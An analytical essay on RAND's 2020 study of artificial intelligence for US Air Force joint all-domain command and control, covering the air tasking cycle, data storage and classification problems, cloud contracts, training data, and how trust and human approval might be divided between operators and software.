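# Sherrill Lingel's RAND findings on data, trust and human control in military AI

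## The study and the command system it examined

Command and control is the exercise of a commander's authority over forces, together with the people, procedures and systems that support it. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Air Force by the nonprofit research organization RAND, examined where artificial intelligence could help with that work across air, space, cyberspace, land and sea. It identified many uses but found that the Air Force was not ready for most of them, usually because of obstacles other than the algorithms. Software could not reach data stored in files and on separate classified networks, the computing systems were old, operators did not trust machine recommendations, and commands outside the air commander's control often held authority over space and cyber forces.

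Sherrill Lingel, the lead author, is a senior engineer at RAND who had worked on related problems. In *Methodology for Improving the Planning, Execution, and Assessment*, Lingel and colleagues examined how the Air Force assigns tasks to its surveillance forces and judges the results. In *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations*, Alkire, Lingel and Hanser (2018) then designed a tabletop exercise for comparing alternative command structures, because most wargames only act out a structure already prescribed.

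The 2020 report has eight authors. The study began in 2019, when Air Combat Command, which trains and equips the Air Force's combat units, asked RAND to recommend uses for AI and for simpler automation. The team gave the Air Force its results that September, and formal peer reviewers and Air Force specialists examined the draft. A second public document, RAND's *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021), followed a year later for the Dubai International Air Chiefs' Conference. It makes the case for AI in command and control, cautions against reading too much into AI's victories in games, and argues that the military must first lay an "information foundation" of orderly, accessible data. Military chiefs at the conference called for nations to share more information, according to Webster's *Data and coding the new weapons in digital age of warfare*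 (2021).

### What "joint all-domain" means

Both documents concern joint all-domain command and control, or JADC2, a term the US military has used loosely. *Joint All-Domain Command and Control*, a background report for Congress (Hoehn, 2021), describes it as the Defense Department's concept for connecting every service's sensors to a single network. Each service had traditionally built its own tactical network, and the Army's could not exchange data with the Navy's or the Air Force's. Under JADC2, algorithms would sift the pooled data, identify targets and recommend the best weapon for each. Officials often compared this to Uber, which matches riders with drivers by position and travel time.

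Lingel and colleagues reviewed briefings, articles and technical reports to find out what "joint all-domain command and control" (JADC2) and its predecessor, "multidomain command and control," meant. They complained that the terms were poorly defined and meant different things to different communities. The definitions did share some ideas: commanders should be able to combine effects from several domains or substitute one for another (e.g., a cyber operation in place of a bomb), information should pass between domains, and some shared framework of command should make both possible. The Pentagon later added a C for "combined" to the front of the name when it included allies in the plan. The older name is still in use, and the Mitchell Institute (2026) used it in a May paper that argues for mobile command networks over fixed infrastructure.

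People have doubted the idea since it was named. Hoehn reported that analysts asked whether such a network could work under heavy electronic attack, what it would cost, who would make decisions when several domains were involved, and how much human involvement would remain if decisions had to be made in real time.

### The air operations center and its 72-hour cycle

The Air Force does most of this work in air operations centers, the headquarters where its staff plan, direct and assess an air campaign. Lingel and colleagues listed seven regional centers, including ones in Germany, South Korea and Qatar, and six functional centers, each handling one kind of operation, such as airlift or cyber. One headquarters plans centrally and the units below it carry out the plan, a model that gained its reputation in the 1991 Gulf War. It requires many people. In the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi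 Freedom* (2003), a statistical summary of the invasion of Iraq, the air commander's staff reported that their own center had 672 people before the war and 1,966 on March 21, 2003, the day large-scale air strikes began. About 43 percent had formal training in how an operations center works.

This work produces the air tasking order, which contains one day's instructions to aircraft. Staff build it through the air-tasking cycle, which nominally lasts 72 hours. The Strategy Division starts by setting objectives, desired effects and guidance for that day. It also recommends how to divide the available air effort among those objectives, which is called apportionment. In the Iraq campaign, on average, about half the effort went to helping ground forces defeat the Iraqi army and about 14 percent went to control of the air and space.

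In the next step, targeting, the land, sea, air and special operations commanders nominate targets, and a targeting cell weighs the nominations against the guidance and ranks them by priority. Targets are counted in aim points, the spots where weapons should land. For Iraq, the U.S. Air Force counted 30,542 nominated aim points, and 25,240 of them reached the joint priority list. More than half of the nominated aim points came from the land commander. Planners then write the master air attack plan, choosing aircraft and munitions for each target, and use it to produce the tasking order.

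Commanders and lawyers review the plan at several levels, and staff must integrate coalition partners or at least keep their operations from interfering with one another. Lingel and colleagues found that coordination meetings, which begin up to 72 hours before the aircraft fly, fill much of the cycle. Wings and squadrons receive the order more than ten hours ahead so that crews can plan their missions in detail. On the day, the Combat Operations Division runs and monitors the flying, and an assessment team compares the results with the objectives and recommends changes to later plans. While crews fly one day's order, staff are already preparing the next two. Joint doctrine allows an even longer cycle, and Hoehn gave the planning horizon for air operations as 72 to 96 hours.

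### Why the authors thought it too slow

The 72-hour cycle gives planners time to pick the weapon most likely to destroy a target while limiting the danger to crews and civilians. Lingel and colleagues accepted that it works well for a long bombing campaign, for strikes on dug-in troops and for surveillance of an insurgency, because in those cases the staff have time to think. They worried about a war with China or Russia, in which the United States would probably be on the defensive, trying to halt a plan that the other side had already set in motion. If the adversary reached its goals in, say, 60 hours, a 72-hour cycle would do little good unless the advance planning had been almost perfect.

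The 60 hours are an illustration, and Lingel's team did not tie them to any particular war plan. If the enemy moves at hour zero and planners immediately begin a fresh order that takes the full 72 hours, the aircraft leave twelve hours after the enemy has won. Other aircraft would fly in the meantime under earlier orders, but staff would have chosen their targets before the attack began. The center would have to redirect those aircraft outside the normal process, and Lingel's team arguably saw its limited ability to do this as a bigger problem than the length of the cycle.

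Lingel and colleagues framed the problem as a contrast between deliberate planning, for targets known in advance, and dynamic planning, for targets or events that appear during operations. When a target appears unexpectedly, staff have to find a suitable aircraft with suitable weapons, clear a route through busy airspace, arrange a tanker if the aircraft has been loitering, coordinate with whoever is watching the target, and get approval to strike if the rules require it. The researchers found that staff did nearly all of this by hand, talking to one another and searching databases that did not connect. Few people were assigned to this work. The dynamic targeting cell is in the Combat Operations Division, almost half of which works on defensive operations, and the rest of the center works almost entirely on deliberate plans.

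To show how much of a war can fall outside the cycle, the authors cited Iraq in 2003, where they wrote that 79 percent of aim points were against targets planned outside it. The figure comes from a U.S. Air Force summary, which counted 15,592 such aim points out of roughly 19,900 struck but labeled them "killbox interdiction" and "close air support." A kill box is a marked-off area in which aircraft may attack the enemy forces they find, and close air support means strikes near friendly troops. The day's order can include both kinds of mission without listing their targets, so the cycle could still have settled who flew and roughly where. Some of the aim points may also have been on a target list beforehand. Planners had listed 12,893 in support of the land campaign, but only 234 strikes appear under fixed land targets, and the published totals do not account for the rest.

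The campaign nevertheless succeeded. Coalition forces declared air supremacy over all of Iraq on April 6, less than three weeks after the invasion began, and lost seven manned aircraft to enemy fire, six of them helicopters. The air commander's staff praised the flexibility of their targeting. The 79 percent is therefore good evidence that advance target planning was marginal to much of the fighting, but rather weak evidence that this hurt the coalition. Lingel and colleagues instead inferred the disadvantages by reasoning that aircraft without assigned targets must wait for them to appear, and that these aircraft, and the tankers and surveillance aircraft supporting them, are less efficient and run greater risks than a force with a prepared mission. The coalition could accept these disadvantages over Iraq, but it might not be able to against modern air defenses over the Taiwan Strait.

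The authors were also concerned that the command centers were vulnerable to attack, which a faster cycle would not fix. The centers in Hawaii and Germany, which would direct an air war against China or Russia, were in unhardened buildings above ground, and an attack on either could kill the people best qualified to plan operations in that region. Backup sites existed, but the authors expected a significant delay while one site assessed the damage and another took over.

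### How the team worked

The researchers reviewed the literature, visited operations centers and read technical documents on the centers' software. They held semistructured interviews with operators, technologists and other Air Force staff, following a prepared outline but leaving room for follow-up questions. They also ran workshops within the project team and drew on concepts from recent wargames.

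Lingel and colleagues first took the centers' existing procedures, asked staff which office software they used and how highly classified their products were, mapped the connections as a network, and searched the map for tasks that a machine could take over. They found such tasks "sprinkled" through the whole process. But space and cyber operations were largely disconnected from that process, and the mix of classification levels complicated almost any use of AI. A more fundamental problem was that this approach took the existing procedures as given. Software that speeds up one step of a three-day cycle doesn't change the meetings, the staffing or the bias toward deliberate planning.

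The team therefore started over and worked backward from three future missions: destroying air defenses, evacuating civilians after a disaster, and running hundreds of small surveillance drones. They imagined how a commander might direct each one about ten years on, and asked what decisions, data and tools that would take. They assumed a more dispersed command structure and did not assume that an operations center building would still exist. Air Combat Command had asked about AI for deliberate planning, but this approach led the team to conclude that dynamic planning would come to dominate. In the air defense case, they concentrated on dynamic targeting during the mission.

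A weakness of the second approach is that nobody has yet fought these missions in the form described. Lingel and her coauthors wrote that the wargame concepts would "purportedly" be cost-effective, and called their three cases simplified abstractions. They relied on expert opinion, not trials with working software, to judge which steps suited a machine.

For those judgments, the researchers defined AI as an academic discipline concerned with machines that demonstrate intelligence. They defined machine learning as the subfield in which machines perform tasks without first receiving explicit instructions, learning instead from training data or interaction with a simulation. They then sorted the technology into six families, including computer vision, language processing and automated planners, and matched these to the steps of each mission.

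That matching is dated because the team finished its research before large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, came into wide use. Its examples of recent progress were programs that had mastered Go, poker and the video game StarCraft. The team thought that language software trained on military chat logs could write tasking messages and perhaps answer simple queries about them, but set aside extended two-way conversation as a much harder problem. Commercial systems now handle such conversation routinely, so the report's estimates of what particular techniques can do reflect 2019. Its observations about inaccessible files and divided authority do not depend on that year's algorithms, but they also describe the Air Force as it was then.

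Outsiders can check only part of the work, because the technical analysis, the details of the assessment and the full descriptions of the three missions are in a companion volume that the public cannot obtain. In the public volume, Lingel and colleagues thank staff from several operations centers by name but do not give the number of interviews, the questions or any count of the answers. These missing details matter most for the claim that operators distrust AI. Lingel and colleagues called that distrust a significant challenge, and the direct evidence they offered from operators is a footnote describing it as a common theme of their site visits. They did not measure trust by survey or by observing whether operators accepted a tool's advice.

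## Preparing the data and the computers

Lingel and colleagues had better evidence about data than about trust, because they saw some of the data faults happen when they visited operations centers. In effect, they recommend saving the data, tagging them, storing them where programs can access them, cleaning them, and then supplying enough computing power to use them.

The existing systems were a poor starting point. The standard center ran more than 40 applications on three to ten networks, with thousands of machine-to-machine interfaces between the applications. The two most common were a chat program and ordinary office software, and neither had an interface with the rest. Other programs therefore could not read much of the staff's discussion and planning.

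### Saving and tagging

Chainsaw, an application that helps staff plan aerial refueling, was the most-used product of Kessel Run, the Air Force's in-house software team, but it did not save the data that users put through it. Lingel and colleagues thought that data might eventually train a nearly autonomous planner that would suggest tanker plans to staff. Kessel Run's commander, Col. Enrique Oti, told Breaking Defense (2019) that most Pentagon software did not generate good data, partly because it was hard to use, and that his team was trying to build software that did.

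The researchers wanted the Air Force to copy commercial firms, which offer a useful application at little or no cost and record how people use it. An operations center would keep everything it produced, including drafts and chat logs, since nobody can predict which records a later tool will need. Chat logs matter because staff reconcile air, space and cyber plans largely by talking and rarely record those negotiations in a form software could learn from.

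Interviewees told the RAND team that staff deleted old files whenever SharePoint, the Microsoft file-sharing system that most centers used, ran out of room. The price of a gigabyte of storage has fallen from millions of dollars to cents, so the more likely cause is that nobody had set a rule for what to keep or provided the space to keep it in. The team recommended setting such a rule and providing the space.

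A program trained only on saved records would probably not be good at planning tanker flights. A log of plans shows what the staff decided, but not whether the aircraft got their fuel on time, and much of it would come from exercises or from wars in which nobody was shooting at the tankers. The program would learn the staff's bad habits along with the good ones.

The next step is tagging, which means attaching machine-readable labels to the data. Some tags describe the data, such as whether a number is a latitude or which sensor measured it and when, while others specify who may see it. Lingel and colleagues found little or no tagging in the centers. They wanted all incoming classified data tagged with its secrecy level, and staff to build routine files from templates with consistent column names so that a program could compare one day's file with the next.

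### Storing data at different secrecy levels

Most centers kept files on local computers and shared them by uploading them to SharePoint or, in some cases, retyping the contents. The team recommended a data lake instead, a shared store that keeps data in their original form so that many programs can use them. The Air Force already had several data lakes, but they were not connected. Lingel and colleagues wrote that this "shotgun approach" cost money and delivered none of the benefit.

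The report's best example of the storage problem is a set of target coordinates. The coordinates start out as secret data, the level at which the center does most of its work. The targeting team then merges them with top-secret material, such as an intelligence report on why the target matters. The merged document takes the highest classification of anything in it, so it sits on a separate top-secret network, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System. The Combat Operations Division needs the coordinates but cannot open the document because it works on the secret network. Someone has to read the numbers off a top-secret terminal and type them into a secret one, which the report calls "hand jamming."

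The networks control access to the whole document, so the coordinates were stuck in it even though they had not become any more secret. Copying them by hand takes time and can introduce errors. A single wrong digit in the minutes of latitude moves the target by at least 1.8 kilometers, because one minute is a nautical mile. Lingel and colleagues saw many airmen copying data by hand but did not report how often they made errors.

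In a data lake, the coordinates would remain in a record tagged secret, separate from the material tagged top secret. One pipeline, a program that moves and processes data automatically, would combine the records for the targeting team on the top-secret network. A second pipeline would read only the coordinates and deliver them to the operations floor on the secret network. The targeting team would still produce a top-secret document, but nobody would lose access to the original coordinates.

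This works best when the coordinates begin on the secret network and nobody changes them. If the targeting team corrects them, or derives new ones from top-secret intelligence, the coordinates have to move from the top-secret network to the secret one. Lingel and colleagues noted that any such transfer needs an approved "cross-domain solution." People on the operations floor must also know which of the many stored coordinates the team has chosen to strike, and that choice might be top secret even if the coordinates are not. Someone with the authority to classify information would have to decide that a bare list of chosen targets can go out at the secret level, and the tag could then record that decision.

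Multilevel security lets one system hold data of several secrecy levels and show each user only what that user is allowed to see. The Shadow Operations Center, an experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base, had already built a small example called OneChat, which gave users a single chat window backed by a database that stored messages at several levels. The researchers hoped that a Pentagon-wide cloud would do this on a larger scale and continuously check its data against the classification rules.

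Policy was also an obstacle. Under originator control, whoever produced a piece of information must approve its release, and the researchers found that data owners had no incentive to go through the process. The Pentagon has since tried to change that. In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, authorized its Chief Digital and AI Office to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. Anyone who refuses a request from that office must justify the refusal to an under secretary within seven days. However, the rule covers only that office's requests, and releases must still follow security guidelines. It does not give an airman on the operations floor a faster way to get a set of coordinates.

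### Cleaning

Raw data contain duplicate entries, typing errors, missing values and mismatched units. Lingel and colleagues wrote that data scientists spend most of their time fixing these problems. The work is hard to automate fully because different tasks need the data in different forms, and because some errors surface only during the analysis, so the cleaning has to start again. The centers relied heavily on Excel, which does not record the cleaning steps and lets a careless user overwrite the raw file.

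A pipeline records the steps for preparing data so that they can be repeated. A data scientist and a maintenance specialist might work out once how to spot duplicates in aircraft repair records, and the pipeline would then apply their rule to each month's new file without altering the original. If the incoming data change unexpectedly, the job typically fails, so someone at least learns that there is a problem. A small team in the center that covers the Middle East had already set up such a system, and its users could view the results on dashboards without making slides.

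The researchers' example of wasted effort was the two hours that staff writing the master air attack plan spent preparing slides before each commander's briefing in an exercise called Pacific Sentry 19-2. The slides had a standard layout, so a pipeline could fill them in and keep them current until the briefing began. Automating them would do little by itself to produce the speed the team wanted, because two hours is less than 3 percent of a 72-hour cycle. The observation also comes from a single exercise. The fresher data might be worth more to the commander than the staff time saved.

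Lingel and colleagues doubted that AI would replace people in data cleaning. Their view is less certain now that language models can write and fix the necessary code, but someone who knows the aircraft may still have to decide whether two similar records describe the same repair.

### Computing power and the JEDI contract

The computers in most centers were slow to load even a large spreadsheet. A data lake spreads the work over many machines. To count how often each type of aircraft flew in ten years of tasking orders, for example, each machine would count the flights by aircraft type in the orders stored on it, and a final step would add the totals. Training large neural networks also requires graphics processors, chips that perform many simple calculations at once.

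The Air Force could build such a system or rent one. Building one would give it full control of its data and let it keep copies at every center, but it would have to buy the servers, power supply and networking in advance and could not expand quickly in a crisis. A cloud company could add capacity almost immediately, would charge less at the start and would handle maintenance and much of the security. Pooling the data creates a security risk in either case. Lingel and colleagues warned that the connections within a data lake create openings for cyberattack, and an intruder might reach material previously stored on many separate drives.

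A distant cloud also depends on communications, which an enemy would attack. The same report warned that planners in Hawaii might struggle to send plans to units in Guam or Japan during a war, because much military traffic travels over leased channels on commercial satellites. The researchers suggested keeping the data lake in the cloud and sending cleaned data to a local database in each center, so that the center would still have the last data it received if the connection failed. In its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the Department of the Air Force (2026) now plans to spread computing among the cloud, bases and aircraft so that AI tools keep working when connections are poor or absent.

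Lingel and colleagues expected the cloud to come from one contract, the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), under which a single company would have served the whole Pentagon for ten years. Defense organizations were running 500 separate efforts to acquire cloud services. The Pentagon wanted one vendor because links between clouds add security risks, and the researchers added that separate clouds make data harder to combine. Microsoft won the contract and Amazon protested. In March 2020, after a court had signaled a flaw in the award, the Pentagon asked for 120 days to reconsider parts of it. The researchers still thought JEDI would probably replace any local system the Air Force bought in the meantime.

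The Pentagon canceled the JEDI cloud contract in July 2021 and, in December 2022, awarded its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The Air Force now builds on that arrangement. Having four suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one of them, but it has had to accept links between clouds, which it once wanted to avoid. The rest of the team's advice still largely applies, because tags and common formats are useful on any supplier's servers.

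### The shortage of training data

The Air Force's records mostly describe counterinsurgency and peacetime operations, because the United States has not recently fought an opponent of equal strength. Even a well-run data lake would have this gap, and exercises did not record data consistently enough to fill it. Lingel and colleagues recommended adding data from simulations and from exercises that mix real crews with simulated forces, but cautioned that simulated data may not apply to real operations. A simulator relies on its designers' guesses about how, say, a Chinese missile crew would respond to jamming, and a program trained in it may learn tactics that work only against the simulated crew.

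The team thought synthetic data would suit its case of hundreds of small surveillance drones better than its air defense case, because the drones are cheap enough for a commander to accept losses and the two sides react less to each other's moves.

A lot of data from the wrong source does not help much either. Commercial image recognizers are trained on photographs of people, animals and cars, and parts of the network become tuned to features common in those pictures. If engineers then retrain the network to find military vehicles in satellite images, it can perform poorly even with seemingly enough examples. From overhead, a truck looks like a small rectangle, without the wheels and doors that a street photograph shows.

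The Department of War's 2026 strategy lists two decades of "combat-proven operational data" among America's advantages. Other militaries may have nothing comparable, but much of the data presumably comes from the kind of war that Lingel's team considered a poor guide to a fight with China or Russia. The department also made an AI-enabled simulation project, called Ender's Foundry, one of its seven priorities.

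Some officers want to rely less on prepared data. In *Accelerating Decision Superiority*, a 2025 panel held by the Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), Maj. Gen. Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, said that AI would have to learn directly from the environment it operates in. Ryan Tseng, a co-founder of the military AI company Shield AI, said on the same panel that its software had flown more than 200 sorties in Ukraine without GPS, and that software that worked one day would not work the next. Ukraine does provide data from a war against a major power, but a system that learns during a war must also make its early mistakes during it, and Tseng's experience is with individual drones, not with planning a large air campaign.

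### The "information foundation" and newer models

Lingel made the strongest case for this preparation, which she called "grunt work," in the 2021 Dubai paper. According to RAND's summary, "little progress can be made" without a foundation of tagged, secure and accessible data. The argument is that commanders and algorithms depend on the same information, so disorder in it limits both. Lingel acknowledged that some uses, such as predicting the status of aircraft, would be easier than others.

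Language models have weakened part of this argument. Older software generally needed someone to specify which column held the fuel load, but a current model can interpret most of a briefing or chat log. Lingel's team partly anticipated this in 2020, when it suggested using language software to extract facts from untagged material, such as a PowerPoint briefing on a scheme of maneuver or a chat message with a new time for a cyber operation. The Department of the Air Force's *Data Strategy* (2026) similarly calls for automated tagging and for search tools that find data by meaning as well as by keyword.

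Labels that convey meaning are therefore less necessary than they were in 2021, but they are still useful where the text does not contain the answer. For example, a model may identify a slide as a tanker plan but be unable to determine whether it is the approved version or an abandoned draft.

Labels that control access are different, because officials often classify information for reasons that do not appear in it. The same coordinates might be public if they come from a map and secret if they come from an intercepted message, and a model cannot determine which from the numbers alone. A model given top-secret documents might reveal their contents to a user without clearance, so the system needs access tags to check the user's rights before it gives the model the documents. Better models may make these tags more important, since a user can ask a model to combine scattered facts that nobody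 would have had time to assemble by hand.

A model also cannot read a file that staff have deleted or that sits on a network it cannot reach. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the Pentagon had approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported the same day that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's AI portal. The department wants such models at every classification level, but an approval for unclassified work does not cover secret coordinates. Lingel's "little progress" was too pessimistic about files without descriptive labels, but more accurate about files that nobody saves or that users cannot reach.

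### What happened to the advice on data policy

Lingel and colleagues addressed their main data recommendation to the Air Force Chief Data Office. They wanted one policy for all operations centers to ensure that staff saved their data, tagged them (including by secrecy level) and had enough storage. Each center could keep its own way of working as long as its data followed a common format. They also suggested experimenting with standards to refine the policy.

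Pentagon leaders soon issued similar orders. On May 5, 2021, according to *Seize the Data Initiative*, the deputy secretary of defense defined the department's data as a strategic asset. A memorandum from that month required the services to maintain catalogs of their data and of the ways to access it. In January 2026, the Department of War told the services to deliver their current catalogs within 30 days and directed its AI office to enforce the department's data rules, which suggests that not all of the services had complied with the earlier requirements.

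The Department of the Air Force described its own data more harshly in its April 2026 data strategy, writing that poor tagging and cataloging had made most of it "undiscoverable and inaccessible." "Most" is probably a judgment rather than a count, because the department also listed being unable to measure data readiness as a problem.

Other officials and contractors have made similar complaints. At the September 2025 panel, Maj. Gen. Michele Edmondson, the Air Force's senior officer for communications and cyber systems, said that a great deal of data from spacecraft went unused. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) had reviewed the wider joint effort for Congress five months earlier. In AFA's *DAF Battle Network* (2026), a panel from February, Taylor Herron of the software company Palantir predicted that gaps between systems, classification levels and services would decide the next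 war, and that mismatched data formats would make those gaps much harder to close. Palantir sells software for closing such gaps, but Lingel's team, which had no product to sell, had described many of the same ones. The Army has a related problem. *The Army wants its units to use more data* (Myers, 2026) reported in November that many units were not built to do this.

The Air Force's new strategy includes the tagging and common standards that the researchers wanted, but it moves away from a central data lake. Groups led by the people who know each kind of data best will manage their own data and publish them through a single searchable catalog. The department complained that its central platforms often gave people only incomplete feeds designed for particular uses. The new approach fits the RAND team's observation that cleaning data requires experience with the specific data set. But it relies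 on many separate groups to do the mundane work well, and the department admits that its leaders have not made that work a priority.

The strategy does not cover the intelligence agencies' data and systems, which the Director of National Intelligence governs by law. The top-secret half of the coordinates example may well fall into that category. If so, the Air Force cannot fix the problem alone. The department expects the strategy to evolve into 2031. Seven years after Lingel's team heard about the deleted SharePoint files, the department listed a failure to enforce its rules on how long to keep data among the gaps it still has to close.

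## Dividing decisions between people and machines

Once software can access the data, commanders have to determine which decisions it may make. To examine this, Lingel and colleagues drew a flow chart for each of their three vignettes of future missions: the attack on air defenses, the evacuation and the drone surveillance. They marked in red the steps that looked suitable for AI or simpler automation, and in black the decisions that people would probably still have to make.

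The evacuation scenario is based on the American response to the 2011 earthquake, tsunami and nuclear accident in Japan, when the military also moved more than 7,000 of its families out of the country. Software would keep a shared picture of evacuees and transport, assign evacuees to transport, and revise routes as conditions changed. It would need data that the other missions did not, such as the path of the radioactive plume, diplomatic clearances and the medical services available. Much of this is routing and scheduling, which suits a machine, but officials would have to decide who leaves first when there are too few seats, because that means weighing the claims of patients, children and their own personnel.

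In the drone vignette, hundreds of cheap aircraft watch about 10,000 square kilometers, with the Taiwan Strait as the example. The drones would fly themselves and operate their own sensors, and only a detection based on combined reports from several drones would trigger the next steps toward a strike. Nobody could review the raw reports. If 300 drones each reported one possible target an hour (an invented rate), a single operator would have 12 seconds for each report.

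People would exercise control mostly before takeoff. Each mission plan would contain settings for the drones' target-recognition software. These settings help determine what the drones report as a target, so approving them may matter more than watching the screen during the flight. The researchers thought a program could easily generate the settings, but that it would be harder to decide which headquarters should issue the plan and who would have authority during the flight.

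### The air defense mission, decision by decision

The air defense vignette allows the least time. It begins when sensors detect a mobile surface-to-air missile launcher. A person decides whether to commit forces to it. This is the only human decision the public text spells out, although the flow chart also refers to rules of engagement, which someone would have to interpret. If the person commits forces, a program recommends a "play," or combination of actions. Other programs find units that could carry it out, choose among them, write the orders, replan aircraft routes and judge afterward whether the attack worked.

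Of these steps, the authors thought route planning was already well developed and assessment might be the area "most ripe" for AI. But errors in assessment can be dangerous, because if software reports that a working launcher is destroyed, the next crew may fly toward it.

Choosing the unit was harder, because sending an aircraft to the launcher can leave another job undone. Lingel and colleagues described a research idea in which units offer their services for a price in an electronic marketplace. A fighter guarding a tanker would have a higher price than an idle one. They said nobody had settled how to calculate the price or what to measure it in, but thought it could in theory be based on each unit's current tasks and their priority. A commander who sets those priorities therefore makes part of the decision in advance, and an operator who sees only the cheapest offer may not notice if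 the priorities are out of date.

According to the report, a modern launcher typically takes 5 to 30 minutes to turn on its tracking radar, fire, pack up and start moving. If everything except human review takes ten minutes (again an invented figure), the commander has 20 minutes to consider a strike on a launcher that stays for 30, but a strike on one that leaves after five is too late even without any review. If software cuts the other steps to four minutes, the commander has 26 minutes in the slow case and one in the fast case, which is enough to approve a recommendation but hardly enough to check where it came from. Automating the surrounding steps can give people more time to think, if commanders do not use all the time saved to strike sooner.

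Commanders could also make some judgments before a mission starts. *What Is JADC2, and How Does It Relate to Training?* (Marler, Sims and colleagues, 2022) describes "conditions-based authorities," which pass to lower commands in circumstances that headquarters has specified in advance. A commander could in principle set similar conditions for software, approving a class of target and the limits on attacking it. But the commander would be judging the class as a whole, without knowing whether a particular launcher will be parked next to a hospital.

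Lingel's team found that some space and cyber capabilities require approval from the secretary of defense or the president, and that permission to use a particular cyber tool can take weeks. A program that recommends such a tool within seconds is therefore useful only if permission has already been granted.

The team listed ten tools across the three missions. Automated airspace clearance, which keeps aircraft and weapons out of one another's way, was the only one useful in all three. Seven others were useful in two missions, and two in just one. Three missions are too few to set the Air Force's priorities, and the team suggested adding more. Airspace clearance still looks like a sensible early choice, because a separate program can check whether two planned routes put aircraft in the same place at the same time. Nobody can check so directly whether a recommended play was the best one.

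### Distrust and calibrated trust

Distrust of AI was a common theme of Lingel and colleagues' site visits. It worried them because, they wrote, commanders who could not trust a machine's risk assessments, recommendations or estimates would be unlikely to make the best decisions.

The researchers also found that few new command technologies had reached the centers and that none of those had used AI. Operators and their commanders had little routine exposure to it. The staff were therefore judging a kind of tool they had probably not used in this job. The published findings do not show whether their distrust was prejudice or reasonable caution about software with no record at the centers.

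The report recommended training to give operators "appropriately calibrated trust," meaning reliance that matches how reliable a tool is in the situation at hand. This differs from simply trusting the tool more. In an invented example, a program makes 90 sound recommendations and 10 bad ones. An operator who simply trusted it more might accept more of the bad recommendations along with the sound ones.

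| Operator | Sound ones accepted | Sound ones lost | Bad ones accepted | Bad share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 63 | 27 | 7 | 10% |
| Rejects 8 bad and 5 sound | 85 | 5 | 2 | 2.3% |

The operator who rejects 30 recommendations at random lets through fewer bad ones, but only by accepting fewer recommendations overall, and those accepted are no better on average than before. The discerning operator accepts more sound recommendations and far fewer bad ones than the one who rejects at random.

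Whether blanket distrust is foolish depends on the stakes. If a sound recommendation gains one unit of value and a bad one loses *c* units, accepting everything yields 90 − 10*c*, while ignoring the program yields zero. An operator who can't tell good advice from bad should ignore the program if a bad recommendation loses more than nine times what a sound one gains. That could easily be the case for a strike near civilians but not for a tanker schedule. The discerning operator's total is 85 − 2*c*, so the program remains worth using until *c* reaches 42.5.

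Reliability also changes with conditions. A program might be right 90 times out of 100 in an exercise and much less often when an enemy jams the sensors and sets out decoys. An operator who had trained with it only in the exercise would trust it too much in war. In the abstract of Lingel's 2021 paper, RAND listed incomplete information, poor data and adversary action among the obstacles to applying game-playing methods to command.

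Too much trust is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking or despite evidence against it. Lingel's team wrote mostly about too little trust, although "calibrated" trust covers both errors. The 5-to-30-minute window makes overreliance more likely because approving a recommendation is quicker than investigating it. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported this concern from a hearing in Washington in September. The critics' warning is not a measurement of how often reviewers miss errors, but the arithmetic of the air defense case supports it. A reviewer also needs some information from outside the program, because more time without it may only delay approval.

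### Whether explanations would help

For the longer term, Lingel and colleagues put much of their hope in explainable AI, methods meant to show people why a system produced a given output. They observed that many fields still preferred simpler statistical models because people could interpret them, while a neural network might have millions of parameters. Explainable AI had progressed most in image recognition, where one technique highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the result and another generates pictures that the system would put in the same category. Work outside images was less advanced, though Microsoft was studying how to produce written explanations for recommendations.

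These techniques could help operators catch some errors. If an image recognizer labels a truck as a launcher but the explanation highlights the road beside it, the operator has a good reason to reject the label. The report describes ways to produce explanations but includes no test of whether operators who saw them made better decisions.

A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a system is reliable. A program may write a plausible explanation that does not describe the calculation behind its recommendation. Even when the explanation is accurate, the calculation can start from a wrong fact, such as a mistyped coordinate or a decoy that the sensors took for a launcher. An explanation also covers only one recommendation, so it does not show how often the system is right.

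The same invented 100 recommendations can illustrate a better test. Suppose that explanations persuade an operator to accept 86 of the 90 sound recommendations and 9 of the 10 bad ones. Bad recommendations then make up 9.5 percent of what the operator accepts, barely below the 10 percent expected with no review. If the explanations for bad recommendations are visibly worse, and the operator still accepts 86 sound recommendations but only 3 bad ones, the share falls to 3.4 percent. The Air Force would need to measure that difference, ideally by planting known errors and comparing operators who see explanations with operators who do not. It could possibly do this in its later experiments in human-machine teaming. Asking operators whether the explanations helped would not be enough, because a fluent explanation of a bad recommendation may be very persuasive.

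*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, is more careful on this point. It recommends tools that trace how a model reached a decision, combined with performance evaluation, analysis after each mission and measures of success that the user defines before deployment. Its two authors insist on evaluation even though they want the military to expand autonomy quickly.

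People usually come to trust one another through experience as well. In *Technology and Trust*, Posey and Stenzel (2024), an American and a German officer writing about NATO, attributed trust between soldiers to serving and training together. Software could build a similar record in exercises, but an update can change how a program behaves overnight, and the operators' experience with the old version may then mislead them.

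### In the loop or on the loop

Lingel and colleagues proposed that AI only make recommendations "for now," with a decisionmaker in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. They wrote that algorithms could slowly take control of more tasks and decisions as explainable AI improved.

In the conclusions of the report's summary, the authors instead call for algorithms that support machine-to-machine processes, with decisionmakers "on-the-loop," watching the process and able to interrupt it. The two passages could describe successive stages, or the authors may have meant on-the-loop control for routine messages and in-the-loop control for strikes. They do not say which, and the summary omits the condition that explanations must improve first.

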